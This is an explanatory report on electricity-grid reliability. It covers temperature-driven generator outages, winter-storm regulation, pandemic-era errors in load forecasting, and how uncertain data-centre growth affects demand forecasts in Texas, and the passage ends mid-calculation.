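X contains the number of degrees above or below 18.3 °C, the squares of those numbers, and the load with its long-term trend removed. β contains the weights that best fit the generator's history. Let f be the resulting hourly chance that a working unit fails, and r the hourly chance that a broken one recovers. In steady conditions, the unit is out for a share f ÷ (f + r) of the time. If f is 0.5% and r is 9.5%, the unit is out 5% of the time. If cold raises f to 3% and lowers r to 7%, it is out 30% of the time. These illustrative values give the two outage rates in the six-unit example.

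Murphy and colleagues simulated the fleet by running every generator through the same history of weather and load 5,000 times. The generators don't affect one another in the model, but a cold night raises the failure rates of many at once, so their outages cluster.

They tested the method by fitting it to data up to 2015 and comparing its results with actual outages from 2016 to early 2018. Its weekly averages had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual ones, compared with 0.11 for standard practice, which gives each unit one constant rate based on the previous five years. Standard practice would have led to buying too little reserve for about ten events since 2000 and too much the rest of the time.

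Temperature affected the reliability of about two thirds of the generators. Every type except nuclear was less reliable in severe cold than standard practice assumed, especially gas and diesel units, and every type did worse in extreme heat. Plants were therefore least reliable at the temperatures that produce the highest loads.

One of the model's largest underestimates of outages was for the January 2014 cold spell known as the polar vortex, when many plants ran out of fuel. Fuel shortages increase disproportionately as the temperature drops, and the model did not include them separately. For Texas in 2021, it would probably have predicted many more outages than a constant outage rate would, but still too few.

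*Modeling Dependent Outages of Electricity Generators* (Malladi, Mendoza-Arriaga and Tompaidis, 2016) outlined a method for estimating how much dependence between outages affects reliability. A fuller study, *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants*, used actual outages in the Texas grid (ERCOT) and the western United States and found strong evidence that plants with the same fuel tend to fail together.

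A year before the storm, Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020) warned in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability* that neglecting temperature posed a substantial risk to resource adequacy. Better modelling did not have to mean buying more capacity. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the paper, PJM could have lowered its reserve margin from 26.6% to 22.9% and saved $315 million a year by buying capacity by the month or season. According to the same account, more research was needed on the risk from long spells of extreme weather, like the one Texas soon had.

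Planners in Texas therefore had good reason before 2021 to reject the assumption that power plants fail independently. They had much less evidence on how bad the outages could get, because the recent record contained few days of severe cold.

### Rules for plants and gas suppliers

Texas acted first on its own plants. Senate Bill 3, enacted in June 2021, requires power companies to prepare their units for weather emergencies and accept inspections. In October 2021, the Public Utility Commission gave owners until 1 December to take specific measures, such as putting up windbreaks, enclosing sensors and repairing insulation, and to use their "best efforts" to fix whatever had frozen the previous winter. In 2022, the commission added a temperature requirement based on the average wind chill over 72 hours.

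The rules for gas are narrower, because Senate Bill 3 requires preparation only from gas facilities that are on a state map of the electricity supply chain and directly serve gas-fired plants. The law also requires regulators to designate critical gas facilities, so that utilities know which circuits to spare when they shed load. Only facilities that have prepared for a weather emergency qualify, which gives their owners a reason to prepare.

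FERC approved a first set of federal cold-weather standards in August 2021. They required plant owners to have a winter plan, but not to install any particular protection or to correct the cause after a unit froze. FERC approved one version of NERC's next standard, EOP-012, in February 2023 while ordering changes, a second in June 2024 and a third in September 2025. Owners must now calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site, protect the parts most likely to freeze, and make a corrective plan after a freeze-related failure. New plants must be able to run at that temperature for 12 hours in a 20-mile-an-hour wind.

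The extreme cold temperature is the level below which 0.2% of the site's hourly winter readings have fallen since the start of 2000. A winter has about 2,160 hours, so on average about four hours a year are colder. Over the 21 winters to 2021, that comes to about 90 hours, mostly during a few long freezes. A plant could therefore meet the standard and still face air below that temperature for much of a storm like the one in February 2021. Starting the record in 2000 also leaves out 1989, and 1983, when Dallas and Houston had several days colder than in 2021.

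### Elliott and Fern

Winter Storm Elliott struck the eastern half of the United States just before Christmas 2022, when EOP-012 had not yet taken effect. FERC and NERC found that 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst point. Grid operators in the Southeast shed more than 5,000 MW of load. PJM shed no load, although forced outages removed about 47,000 MW, nearly a quarter of its capacity. Most of the freeze-related failures again happened at temperatures above the plants' stated minimum operating temperatures.

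Elliott reached a region where winters are colder than in Texas, so it is hard to blame the 2021 failures only on Texan plants or the Texan market. The storm also exposed the weakness of capacity credits based on a plant's average outage rate. In 2024, PJM replaced such credits with its current ratings, which count a gas turbine without a second fuel at 61% of its capacity.

PJM's method reuses plants' records from past days with similar weather. Those records reflect any cause that made plants fail together, including a gas shortage that nobody thought to model, but few come from very cold days. Murphy and colleagues instead use a formula fitted to temperature, which can estimate outages on days colder than any on record, but only from the causes included in the formula.

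In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought ice and severe cold to states from Texas to the Northeast, but ERCOT did not have to shed load. Most of the customers who lost power, many of them in Tennessee, Mississippi and Louisiana, did so because ice brought down local lines. The absence of load shedding in Texas is some evidence that its plants are better prepared. But the cold there was less severe and shorter than in 2021, and the state had since added a lot of solar power and battery storage, so Fern does not show how the gas supply and the plants that depend on it would perform in a freeze as long as the one in 2021.

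## What did the pandemic lockdowns do to demand forecasts?

When governments closed offices, shops and schools in the spring of 2020 to slow COVID-19, electricity use fell by a tenth or more in many places within weeks. Many day-ahead forecasts became much less accurate, because forecasters had fitted their models to years in which people went out to work on weekdays. Forecasters knew the temperature well enough, but load no longer followed the weather and the calendar in the usual way. In Texas a year later, by contrast, ERCOT's load models were nearly right once given the right temperatures.

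### How far load fell

*The Immediate Impacts of COVID-19 on European Electricity Systems* (Bompard, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) compared April 2020, when lockdowns were strictest, with April 2019. Electricity consumption in the European Union fell 12.6%, from 207 to 181 terawatt-hours. The paper also corrected the changes for temperature, using a fitted curve of demand.

| Country | Change in demand | After correcting for temperature |
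|---|---|---|
| Italy | −20.9% | −21.2% |
| France | −18.9% | −11.6% |
| Spain | −16.9% | −16.2% |
| United Kingdom | −15.2% | |
| Germany | −8.3% | −8.0% |
| Sweden | −0.3% | |
| Norway | +5.3% | |

The weather correction matters most in France, where many homes heat with electricity and April was 2.5 degrees warmer than a year earlier. The weather caused more than a third of the French fall in demand.

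The strictness of the lockdown explains much of the difference between countries in how far load fell. Werth, Gravino and Prevedello (2021) compared the fall in load in 16 countries with nine kinds of government measure in *Impact analysis of COVID-19 responses on energy grid dynamics in Europe*. Load fell further where school closures, workplace closures, stay-at-home orders and limits on travel within the country were longer or stricter, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.64. An index combining these four measures had a correlation of 0.73, but a high correlation was likely because they chose the measures that each correlated with the fall. Load also stayed below normal after the confinements ended.

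In North America, the fall was mostly smaller. In the first three weeks of lockdown, demand was about 7.5% below normal in New York State and 12% below in New York City. In PJM, demand fell 10.6% between 1 March and 7 April. An early estimate for Texas was a fall of only 2%. The fall was also much smaller over a whole year than over a month. Spain's demand for 2020 was 5.5% lower than in 2019, according to Red Eléctrica's *The Spanish Electricity System 2020* (2022).

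### Weekdays that looked like Saturdays

The lockdowns reduced electricity demand by different amounts at different times of day. A uniform fall would have been easy to forecast after a few days. On weekdays in New York City, morning demand fell by 17% and night-time demand by 7%. New York State's morning peak was much flatter and came about an hour and a half later.

During lockdown, demand in Italy and France rose about half as steeply on working-day mornings as in April 2019, and demand on working days looked much like that on the previous year's weekends and holidays. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, also found that the daily pattern in both countries moved towards that of a Saturday.

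After lockdown began in March 2020, Great Britain's morning peak in electricity demand moved from about 8 to 9 a.m. Engineers at the University of Edinburgh compared the weeks beginning 2 and 23 March in *Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain* (2021). Average demand was 24% lower in the second week, peak demand 20% lower and minimum demand 10% lower. These figures probably overstate the lockdown's effect, because the later week was about two degrees warmer, which would account for roughly two percentage points of the drop, and demand normally falls during March as the days lengthen.

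### Why the models missed it

On a 17-degree weekday, the equation for an imaginary grid the size of New England's forecasts a 6 p.m. load of 12 GW plus half of yesterday's error. Suppose a lockdown cuts the true load to 10 GW and keeps it there.

- On the first day, the forecast is 12 GW, which is 20% too high.
- On the second day, yesterday's error is −2 GW, so the forecast is 12 − 0.5 × 2 = 11 GW, which is still 10% too high.
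- On every later day, the same calculation gives 11 GW again.

The coefficient of 0.5 comes from normal years, when about half of any unexplained deviation lasted until the next day. The model therefore adjusts for only half of a lasting change, and the forecast stays 10% too high until someone refits the model or corrects the forecast by hand.

Recent load data helped New York's forecasts in a similar way. A neural network that was trained on normal years and did not use recent load had a typical error of about 1,400 MW in the first week of lockdown, compared with about 700 MW for NYISO's own forecast, which does use it.

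### How large the errors were, and how long they lasted

For New York, one can follow the day-ahead errors week by week. These are root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large misses than a simple average does:

| Period | New York State | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of hours, 2013–2020 | 666 MW | 155 MW |
| 16–22 March (schools closed) | 326 MW | 272 MW |
| 23–29 March (first week of lockdown) | 695 MW | 349 MW |
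| 30 March–5 April | 588 MW | 397 MW |
| 6–12 April | 579 MW | 315 MW |

The statewide error doubled when the lockdown began, but only to about its long-run level. That level includes summers, when load and errors are larger, so the comparison makes the March error look less unusual than it was. In the city, the error rose to about two and a half times its usual size, and by the third week it was falling but still twice as large as usual. A recovery time of two to three weeks is therefore reasonable for the state but too short for the city.

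Forecast errors at the French electricity company EDF rose more in percentage terms. Its main type of model usually has an error of about 1%, but Obst and colleagues, who work there, report errors of around 5% in the first few weeks of lockdown. Behaviour changed abruptly in the first month and settled in the second.

In Spain, the usual forecast error was about 1.5%, according to *Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (Caro and Juan, 2022), which the Spanish grid operator funded. The lockdown unexpectedly disrupted forecasts for public holidays. Demand on 1 May is normally about 25% lower than on neighbouring days of the same type, but in 2020 it was only 15% lower because many businesses had already closed. If the neighbouring days had a load of 20 GW, a model that applied the usual reduction would have forecast 15 GW, while the actual load would have been 17 GW. That forecast would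 have been about 12% too low, whereas most other lockdown errors were too high.

Great Britain was an exception, because its day-ahead forecasts became more accurate. This may be because demand that varies less over the day is easier to forecast, although the comparison rests on a few working days. Forecasts made about an hour ahead became slightly worse. The volume of last-minute corrections to balance supply and demand rose to its highest weekly level in 2019 and 2020. The Edinburgh engineers suspect that the larger share of wind and solar power was the main reason, but they found the same link only about 20% of the time between January and March, so it is unclear how much the lockdown itself contributed.

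### What the errors cost in PJM

PJM's average day-ahead forecast error reached about 3% in March 2020, the fourth-worst month since January 2014. The error was even higher in the first week of April. The data end on 7 April, so they don't show how long recovery took.

The calculation behind these figures starts by matching each hour of 2020 with an hour from an earlier year that fell at the same time on the same day of the week and had the most similar weather. The difference gives the fall in load of 10.6%. For the errors, it uses the forecast that PJM published at 9:45 a.m., shortly before the day-ahead market closed, and compares it with the metered load for each hour. The average percentage error shows how well the forecast performed. The total error in megawatt-hours serves as a rough measure of cost:

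total error = Σ |actual − forecast|

March 2020 ranked only 23rd of the 76 months by total error, because demand is low in March and a few per cent of a low load is not much energy. The extra cost was therefore probably small, though this method only ranks the months and doesn't estimate costs in dollars. It also counts every megawatt-hour equally, but having too much power on a mild day usually costs far less than having too little on a hot afternoon, so the same total error could have cost much more in July.

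### Repairing the models

Operators began with manual corrections. EDF's experts adjusted the output of its models, and NYISO staff compared the new daily pattern with that of a heavy snow day, when many people stay at home. People can make such corrections on the first day, before there is any data from the new conditions, but they have to guess the size of the change.

A second fix gives recent days more weight. In one version that Obst and colleagues tested, an observation's weight shrinks exponentially with age. If the weight falls by about 10% a day, data from a week ago count half as much as today's, and data from a month ago count about 5% as much. Discounting old data quickly helps the model adapt, but it also makes the model react to random noise, so its forecasts are worse in normal times.

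Their other methods try to avoid this trade-off. One keeps the shape of each effect in the model, such as the curve for temperature, and adjusts only a multiplier for each. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time, updates the multipliers after each new observation. For a single quantity, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + gain × error

gain = variance of the estimate ÷ (variance of the estimate + variance of the noise)

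Suppose the estimate of the imaginary grid's load is 12 GW and the actual load is 10 GW. In normal times, the estimate's variance is small. If it is a ninth of the noise variance, the gain is 10% and the new estimate is 11.8 GW. When the lockdown began, Obst and colleagues made the estimate's variance very large to account for the break. If it were nine times the noise variance, the gain would be 90% and the new estimate 10.2 GW. The gain then falls again as data accumulate. This works well if the date of the break is known, as it was for the lockdown, which the government had announced.

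They also used fine-tuning, which starts from the old model and gradually adjusts its coefficients to fit the new data. Italy had locked down a week before France, so they could adjust the French model to the Italian change and have a usable forecast from the first day of the French lockdown. They report errors close to those before the lockdown, though they used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones.

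### Weekends and phone data as substitutes

Wang and Wang tried two other sources of information on New York's load. They trained their three neural networks only on weekends from before the stay-at-home order, because weekends resembled the lockdown. Then they retrained the networks every week with the latest lockdown data and one of three extra inputs: weather, people's movements or COVID-19 cases. The movement data came from Google's reports on visits to workplaces and time spent at home. The table shows each network's average percentage error. Every row except the first covers the ten weeks after the order.

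| Training data and extra input | Fully connected | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order, for comparison | 2.97% | 3.22% | 2.78% |
| All earlier days, weather | 4.48% | 5.32% | 4.85% |
| Earlier weekends, weather | 4.04% | 3.85% | 4.13% |
| Weekends and lockdown weeks, weather | 4.08% | 4.26% | 4.04% |
| Weekends and lockdown weeks, movement | 4.84% | 5.21% | 5.26% |
| Weekends and lockdown weeks, cases | 7.15% | 5.38% | 8.05% |

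LSTM and GRU are networks that carry information forward from earlier hours. Weekend data removed about 70% of the extra error for the LSTM and roughly a third for the other two models. Even the best result was less accurate than normal.

Wang and Wang conclude that movement data helped slightly, but they compare every network with the LSTM's baseline of 5.32%. Movement data improved only the LSTM relative to its own baseline, and weather was a better input than movement for all three networks. Each network received either weather or movement data, so the test doesn't show what movement data would add to weather. Obst and colleagues cite separate work in which movement data did help a network trained on several regions at once.

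Retraining every week also had a drawback. Errors rose sharply in the seventh week, and Wang and Wang could not explain why. Unusual data from the sixth week may have skewed the networks, which is a risk for any method that learns quickly from a few days of data.

### Detecting that a model has stopped working

A forecaster doesn't always know when a break has happened. López, Valero and Senabre (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting*, propose a method for identifying when a forecasting system is "out of control". They find that correcting the output during such periods, without changing the model, reduces errors.

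The term comes from quality control in factories, where inspectors track a measurement and stop the line when it drifts further than chance would explain. For example, a forecaster could track the average of the last seven daily errors, in which high and low errors mostly cancel if the forecast is sound. If daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the seven-day average has a standard deviation of 1.5 ÷ √7, or about 0.57%. The forecaster might set an alarm at three times that, or 1.7%. Suppose a lockdown makes every forecast 5% too high and the errors before it averaged zero. The seven-day average is 1.4% after two days and 2.1% after three, so the alarm goes off on the third day. The forecaster could then subtract the recent average error from each new forecast until the errors return to normal.

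Real forecast errors tend to persist from one day to the next, which makes false alarms more common than this calculation suggests. A lower limit would catch a break sooner but raise more false alarms. Holidays need separate treatment, because an ordinary bad forecast on 1 May could set off the detector when there has been no lasting change.

*Load forecasting* (Lopez Garcia, 2025) contains the data behind the paper, including forecasts of Spain's load every 15 minutes in 2019 and 2020 from an autoregressive model (one that relies on past load), a neural network and a combination of the two. It also includes Germany's published forecasts, which had a constant bias that the researchers removed. This correction would be necessary in practice too, because a constant bias would permanently trigger a detector that assumes an average error of zero.

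### Why the lights stayed on

Most of the errors led operators to prepare too much power. A plant that starts up unnecessarily wastes fuel and money, but operators can lower its output within minutes or hours. In New York, the prices NYISO pays for reserves and similar services did not rise significantly. In Great Britain, frequency stayed within its legal limits and closer to 50 Hz than before the lockdown, though it was above 50 Hz more often.

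Grid operators also protected the people who run the system. At NYISO, 37 operators, managers and support staff volunteered to live in isolation.

Low demand also made the grid harder to operate. *System operations impact of COVID-19*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists high voltage and congestion alongside forecast errors. Long lines that carry little power tend to raise the voltage, and operators often rely on large power plants to lower it. But wind and solar farms have almost no fuel costs, so they kept running while other plants shut down. In one hour of April 2020, renewable sources including hydropower covered 97% of Spain's demand, compared with a highest hourly share of 65% in April 2019. Operators had to pay some conventional plants to run anyway, so balancing costs rose even as average wholesale prices in Europe fell by 60% from a year earlier, according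 to Bompard and colleagues.

At least one sign of possible shortage came on the evening of 25 March, when Great Britain's operator raised its estimate of the probability of a shortfall to 4.5 times its figure from 12 hours earlier. The earlier figure was very small, so the new one may still have been small. A more worrying sign came on 4 March, before the lockdown, when the price for correcting imbalances reached £2,242 per megawatt-hour, the highest in 19 years. When supply is scarce, Britain can set this price by multiplying the probability of a shortfall by £6,000. If that formula set the price, the probability was about 37%.

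### What if demand had risen instead?

Bompard and colleagues note that the risks are greater when demand rises. In a mild spring, operators could usually make up for a forecast that was 5% too low by using reserves and starting idle plants, which is why Spain's underestimates on holidays did little harm. On a day when supply was as tight as it was in New England on 11 June 2026, the same error could force load shedding if generators also failed.

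The lockdowns mainly affected day-ahead forecasts. Planners had little reason to change their LOLE estimates for 2020, because most shortage risk comes from summer and winter peaks. The lockdowns had more influence on later studies that used load data from 2020. MISO, for example, fits its load model to the latest five years of data. If load in one of those years is 5.5% lower than normal and planners do not correct for it, the five-year average is 1.1% too low. Delays to new power plants and lower electricity prices, which discourage investment, could also have reduced future supply.

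The lockdowns also changed demand by far more than the loss-of-load models allow for. PJM's present model uses a standard deviation of 1.2% for errors in daily load. The fall of 10.6% in spring 2020 was almost nine times as large, so under the model a change of that size, up or down, would be practically impossible.

A lasting 10.6% rise in demand would add about 17,400 MW to the 164,186 MW peak that PJM forecast for the year starting June 2027, using up more than half of PJM's 20% reserve margin. On Preston's test grid, a 5.7% increase in load made shortage days ten times as frequent. If the same pattern held for larger increases, a 10.6% rise would raise the LOLE from 0.1 days a year to about seven. Forecasters could probably correct a day-ahead model within weeks, but building enough plants to meet the extra demand would take years.

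## Can demand still be forecast when a few data centres drive its growth?

The lockdowns of 2020 cut load by about a tenth, and forecasters needed weeks to adjust. Data centres have created much greater uncertainty in forecasts for the years ahead. In April 2026, ERCOT forecast a 2032 Texas peak of 111 GW counting only large customers already on the grid, and 368 GW including those that utilities said were coming. The second figure is more than four times the record Texas load at the time. Which forecast proves closer depends mainly on what a limited number of companies decide to build, and that is hard to predict from past weather and load.

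### One site, one decision

Ordinary demand is predictable because it averages over many customers, but a single data-centre campus can use as much power as hundreds of thousands of homes. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings on its campus in Abilene, Texas, were ready, and the research group Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 MW (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A forecaster looking several years ahead can't treat such a campus as 618 MW give or take a few per cent, because the whole load may never arrive.

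Take a grid with an expected peak of 20 GW and a forecast error with a standard deviation of 0.4 GW, or 2%. A company then plans a 1 GW site that has an even chance of opening in time. The average forecast rises to 20.5 GW, but the actual peak will probably be near 20 GW or near 21 GW. The site's own standard deviation is 0.5 GW, so the peak's becomes

√(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64 GW

Now compare other ways in which 1 GW might arrive, each with the same even chance:

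| Possible new load | Standard deviation of the new load | Standard deviation of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 businesses of 1 MW, deciding separately | 16 MW | 400 MW |
| 10 sites of 100 MW, deciding separately | 158 MW | 430 MW |
| 10 sites of 100 MW, all waiting on one decision | 500 MW | 640 MW |
| 1 site of 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 640 MW |

If the growth in demand comes from a thousand businesses, the peak has a 38% chance of being within 200 MW of the 20.5 GW forecast. If it comes from one big site, the chance falls to 19% and the 90th percentile of the peak rises from 21.0 to 21.3 GW, although the average is the same.

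Splitting the load among ten sites makes demand easier to forecast only if the sites' owners decide independently. Data-centre developers often don't, because they depend on the same few AI companies as tenants, the same supply of chips and the same investors. A fall in AI spending would delay many sites at once, much as the 2008 recession threw off forecasts across the industry.

Developers also ask for more connections than they need. A developer that wants one site can apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets power first. If it files a 500 MW project with four utilities, it adds 2,000 MW to their queues but at most 500 MW to demand. Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, prove that they control a site and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

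### Forecasts with and without the requests

NERC's ten-year assessment of 29 January 2026 projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW and winter peak demand by 245 GW, up from 132 GW and 149 GW in the previous edition. POWER's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* reports that these are the fastest growth rates since NERC began tracking them in 1995, and that data centres and the digital economy account for most of the growth. The projections date from mid-2025 and leave out projects that utilities still consider speculative. John Moura, who directs NERC's reliability assessments, said NERC was taking "quite a bit of a haircut" off the list of possible sites.

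Less than three months later, ERCOT's preliminary forecast had Texas alone growing by about 282 GW by 2032, more than NERC expected for the whole continent by 2035. The figures differ so much because, under a new state process, ERCOT added up the large loads that utilities reported. ERCOT's base forecast, which covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar and existing large customers, rises only from 98,087 MW in 2026 to 111,318 MW in 2032, according to *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (Sinha, 2026). The remaining 256 GW of the 2032 forecast came from the utilities' reports. ERCOT said the total was not a prediction of what companies would build.

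In its April bulletin, ERCOT (2026) reported 445.8 GW of large-load applications. Only 5.9 GW, or 1.3%, was drawing power, and nobody had yet submitted any studies for 321 GW.

ERCOT discounts such requests before it plans with them. Utilities had reported enough contracts and letters of intent to bring the 2030 peak to 208 GW, and ERCOT's adjusted forecast cut this to 138 GW. In *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, the consultancy Ascend Analytics assumed that 55.4% of the proposed load would materialise, with delays, and arrived at 120 GW. Texas RE (2026) attributes about 28 GW of ERCOT's 138 GW to "officer letters", in which a utility's officer vouches for a planned load without a signed contract.

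ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators two kinds of discount for the 2026 forecast. One was a realisation rate. In 2025, utilities had told ERCOT which data centres and other computing loads to expect by 1 March 2026, and the rate was the share of these that had started. If a quarter had started, planners would count a quarter of later requests. The rate is based on a single year, and it can't distinguish projects that are late from those that will never open.

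The other option, which ERCOT recommended, was to rely on Batch Zero, its first joint study of large projects asking to connect. Batch Zero covers projects of 75 MW or more, and ERCOT sorts them by how far they have advanced. The Public Utility Commission chose this option on 18 June. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives ERCOT's provisional sorting in September:

| Tier | Projects | Load |
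|---|---|---|
| Base load: mature projects with finished studies | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load: ERCOT must still determine how much the grid can serve | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from this round | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The tiers add up to 496.5 GW, more than the 474 GW reported for the whole queue in August, so the two counts probably cover different sets of requests.

The commission told ERCOT to use only the base-load tier. Adding 66.4 GW to the base forecast for 2032 gives about 178 GW, roughly twice today's record. This sum is rough because sites may start late or draw less power than they requested. It is consistent with *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026), published in late July.

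Counting only mature projects gives every other project a probability of zero, so it is less cautious than it looks. If, for illustration, 80% of the base load, 25% of the studied load and 2% of the excluded load eventually arrived, the total would be about 91 GW, well over 66.4 GW. More than half of the difference between the tiers' sizes and their likely contributions would then depend on guesses about projects that planners know little about.

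### What the summer of 2026 showed

Texas had a first test of these methods within months.

| Forecast of the Texas peak, summer 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| April filing, with the large loads that utilities reported | about 112 |
| April filing, base forecast | 98.1 |
| NERC's January assessment | 94.7 |
| ERCOT's own expected range in April | 90.5–98 |
| Actual record | a little over 90 |

The range and the 112 GW figure come from Utility Dive. The forecast that included the utilities' reports was more than a fifth too high only four months ahead, and the base forecast was about 8% too high. ERCOT's expected range was the most accurate, though the peak fell near its lower end. A single summer is limited evidence of how accurate the forecasts are, because milder weather than usual would also have lowered the peak.

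ERCOT's load averaged a record 74.5 GW over the week of 22 August, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). But the peak had risen only about 2% a year since the previous record in 2023, and doubling by 2032 would require growth of about 12% a year.

### Will the data centres be built?

Few people defend the 368 GW figure. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he believed it overstated future growth. The analyst Eli Rubin called a tripling of the peak within three years "all but physically impossible", as Rigzone's *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak* reports. Modo Energy's *ERCOT Market Outlook Report* (2026) expects a peak of only 129 GW by 2040, with large loads adding 25 GW. Modo also cut its 2027 forecast by 8 GW in one quarter, partly because Batch Zero made it harder for projects to qualify.

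Forecasts have often been too high. Nearly all the western US utilities that made plans in the mid-2000s overestimated demand growth. In 1999, a widely quoted Forbes article claimed that the internet economy could soon use half of all US electricity, but a decade later data centres used about 2%. According to National Law Review (2026), the US Energy Information Administration forecast that Texas demand would grow 14% in the first nine months of 2026, then lowered the figure because large sites were connecting more slowly than expected.

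Planners are also arguably now forecasting too little demand, at least once they have applied their discounts. Several regions lowered their forecasts for summer 2026 because data centres were late, yet the total for all regions still rose by more than 11 GW over the previous year's projections. NERC expects its own growth figures to be lower than the technology industry's. In Virginia, the utility Dominion had contracts for 40 GW of data-centre power in December 2024, up 88% in five months, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. ERCOT (2026) reports that companies can now build large sites faster than it can study and approve the transmission lines to serve them.

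There is strong evidence against the 368 GW figure, but little for or against one between 120 and 180 GW. Counting construction sites won't settle the question, because some data centres have their own power supply. Kern mentions a power plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection, and a data centre supplied that way adds nothing to the load ERCOT has to serve.

### The pause and the audit

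Texas regulators had linked the official forecast to Batch Zero, so a delay to Batch Zero also delayed the forecast. On 3 August 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to finish classifying projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a grid connection. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day, along with approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

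The forecast was already late before the pause. ERCOT skipped its May report on capacity and demand and expected the state's reliability assessment to be late because the assessment needed the Batch Zero figures. In the meantime, ERCOT (2026) sent NERC a "placeholder" forecast that combined the new base forecast with the previous year's estimate of large loads. ERCOT still completed its provisional sorting of projects in September, but the audit could remove some of them.

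By early November, 93% of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott had told state environmental officials in September to stop issuing permits for data centres, and they resumed on 16 November. The pause on grid connections was apparently still in force on 28 November. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December on which projects remained eligible, and the commission planned to discuss the findings a week later.

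The election on 3 November added another uncertainty. Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott and has promised a moratorium on data centres until lawmakers pass stricter rules, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports. A moratorium would delay hundreds of projects together, so its effect wouldn't average out across ten separate sites.

### When data centres leave the grid together

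Data centres that do open can also disconnect from the grid in seconds. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches at both ends of the line each tried three times to reconnect it, but the fault remained. Nearby voltage dipped to 25–40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

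NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how the data centres' equipment responded. During a dip, batteries keep the computers running, and the site normally returns to grid power once the voltage recovers. But many sites also count the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute, the controls switch the site to its backup supply until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and stayed off for hours, and the total loss reached about 1,500 MW.

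Each owner had chosen sensible settings to protect its own computers. Because many chose similar settings, a fault on one line disconnected a load the size of a large nuclear plant's output.

Losing that much load at once pushes up frequency and voltage, and if they rise far enough, other equipment disconnects to avoid damage. In July 2024, frequency reached only 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC noted that planners had traditionally prepared for sudden losses of generation, not for simultaneous losses of load on this scale.

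A second event in Virginia followed in February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW. In the third, on 22 July 2026, a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line came loose, apparently because someone had tightened its bolts incorrectly, and data centres moved about 3,800 MW to backup power (Wharton 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). That was 22% of the load in Dominion's area. The first 3,000 MW or so disconnected within half a minute, which raised the voltage and caused about 1,100 MW more to disconnect. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. The sites returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

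According to Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM, the protective equipment on the line had worked as designed, so the data centres should have stayed connected. He thinks they are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early.

Texas has ride-through rules that require large computing loads to stay on the grid through specified dips in voltage and changes in frequency. ERCOT's board adopted them on 2 June 2026, and the commission approved them on 9 July. ERCOT had found four groups of sites that could together drop more than 3,200 MW in a fault if every approved site reached full size. Such a loss would matter more in Texas than in Virginia, because ERCOT's grid is smaller and has few links to its neighbours.

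National rules will take longer. FERC has ordered NERC to file a first set of standards for computing loads by the end of 2026, but these will cover connection requirements and data. NERC does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

### What happens to the LOLE

These disconnections are failures of security, so the loss-of-load expectation doesn't include them. Uncertainty about which sites will open does affect it, as does data centres' steady power use.

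Suppose that on the 20 GW grid with the uncertain 1 GW site, shortage days become ten times as frequent for each 5.7% rise in peak load, as on Preston's test grid. Suppose also that planners buy enough capacity for an LOLE of 0.1 days a year at the average forecast of 20.5 GW. If the site doesn't open, the LOLE is about 0.04. If it does, the LOLE is about 0.27. The average of the two is 0.15, which is 50% above the target. If planners ignore the site and buy only enough capacity to meet the target at 20 GW, the average is about 0.43.

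In Texas, the forecasts differ too much for this kind of adjustment. ERCOT's adjusted forecast for 2029 was 127,905 MW, and the April 2026 filing gave 278,003 MW. No plausible set of power plants could meet the second figure, so a model that used it would show shortages on a large share of days.

Data centres also add load at night and on mild days, when air conditioners are off. In ERCOT's adjusted forecast, summer load grows between 2027 and 2030 by 34.3 GW at 5 p.m. and by 35.1 GW at 9 p.m., when the state's solar panels have stopped generating.

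The six-unit grid, with its ten hot days at 350 MW and 355 ordinary days at 250 MW, can illustrate the effect. Its LOLE was 0.053. If air conditioning adds 60 MW on the hot days only, the LOLE is

10 × 0.03277 + 355 × 0.0000864 ≈ 0.36 days a year

If a data centre adds 60 MW every day, the ordinary days become much riskier:

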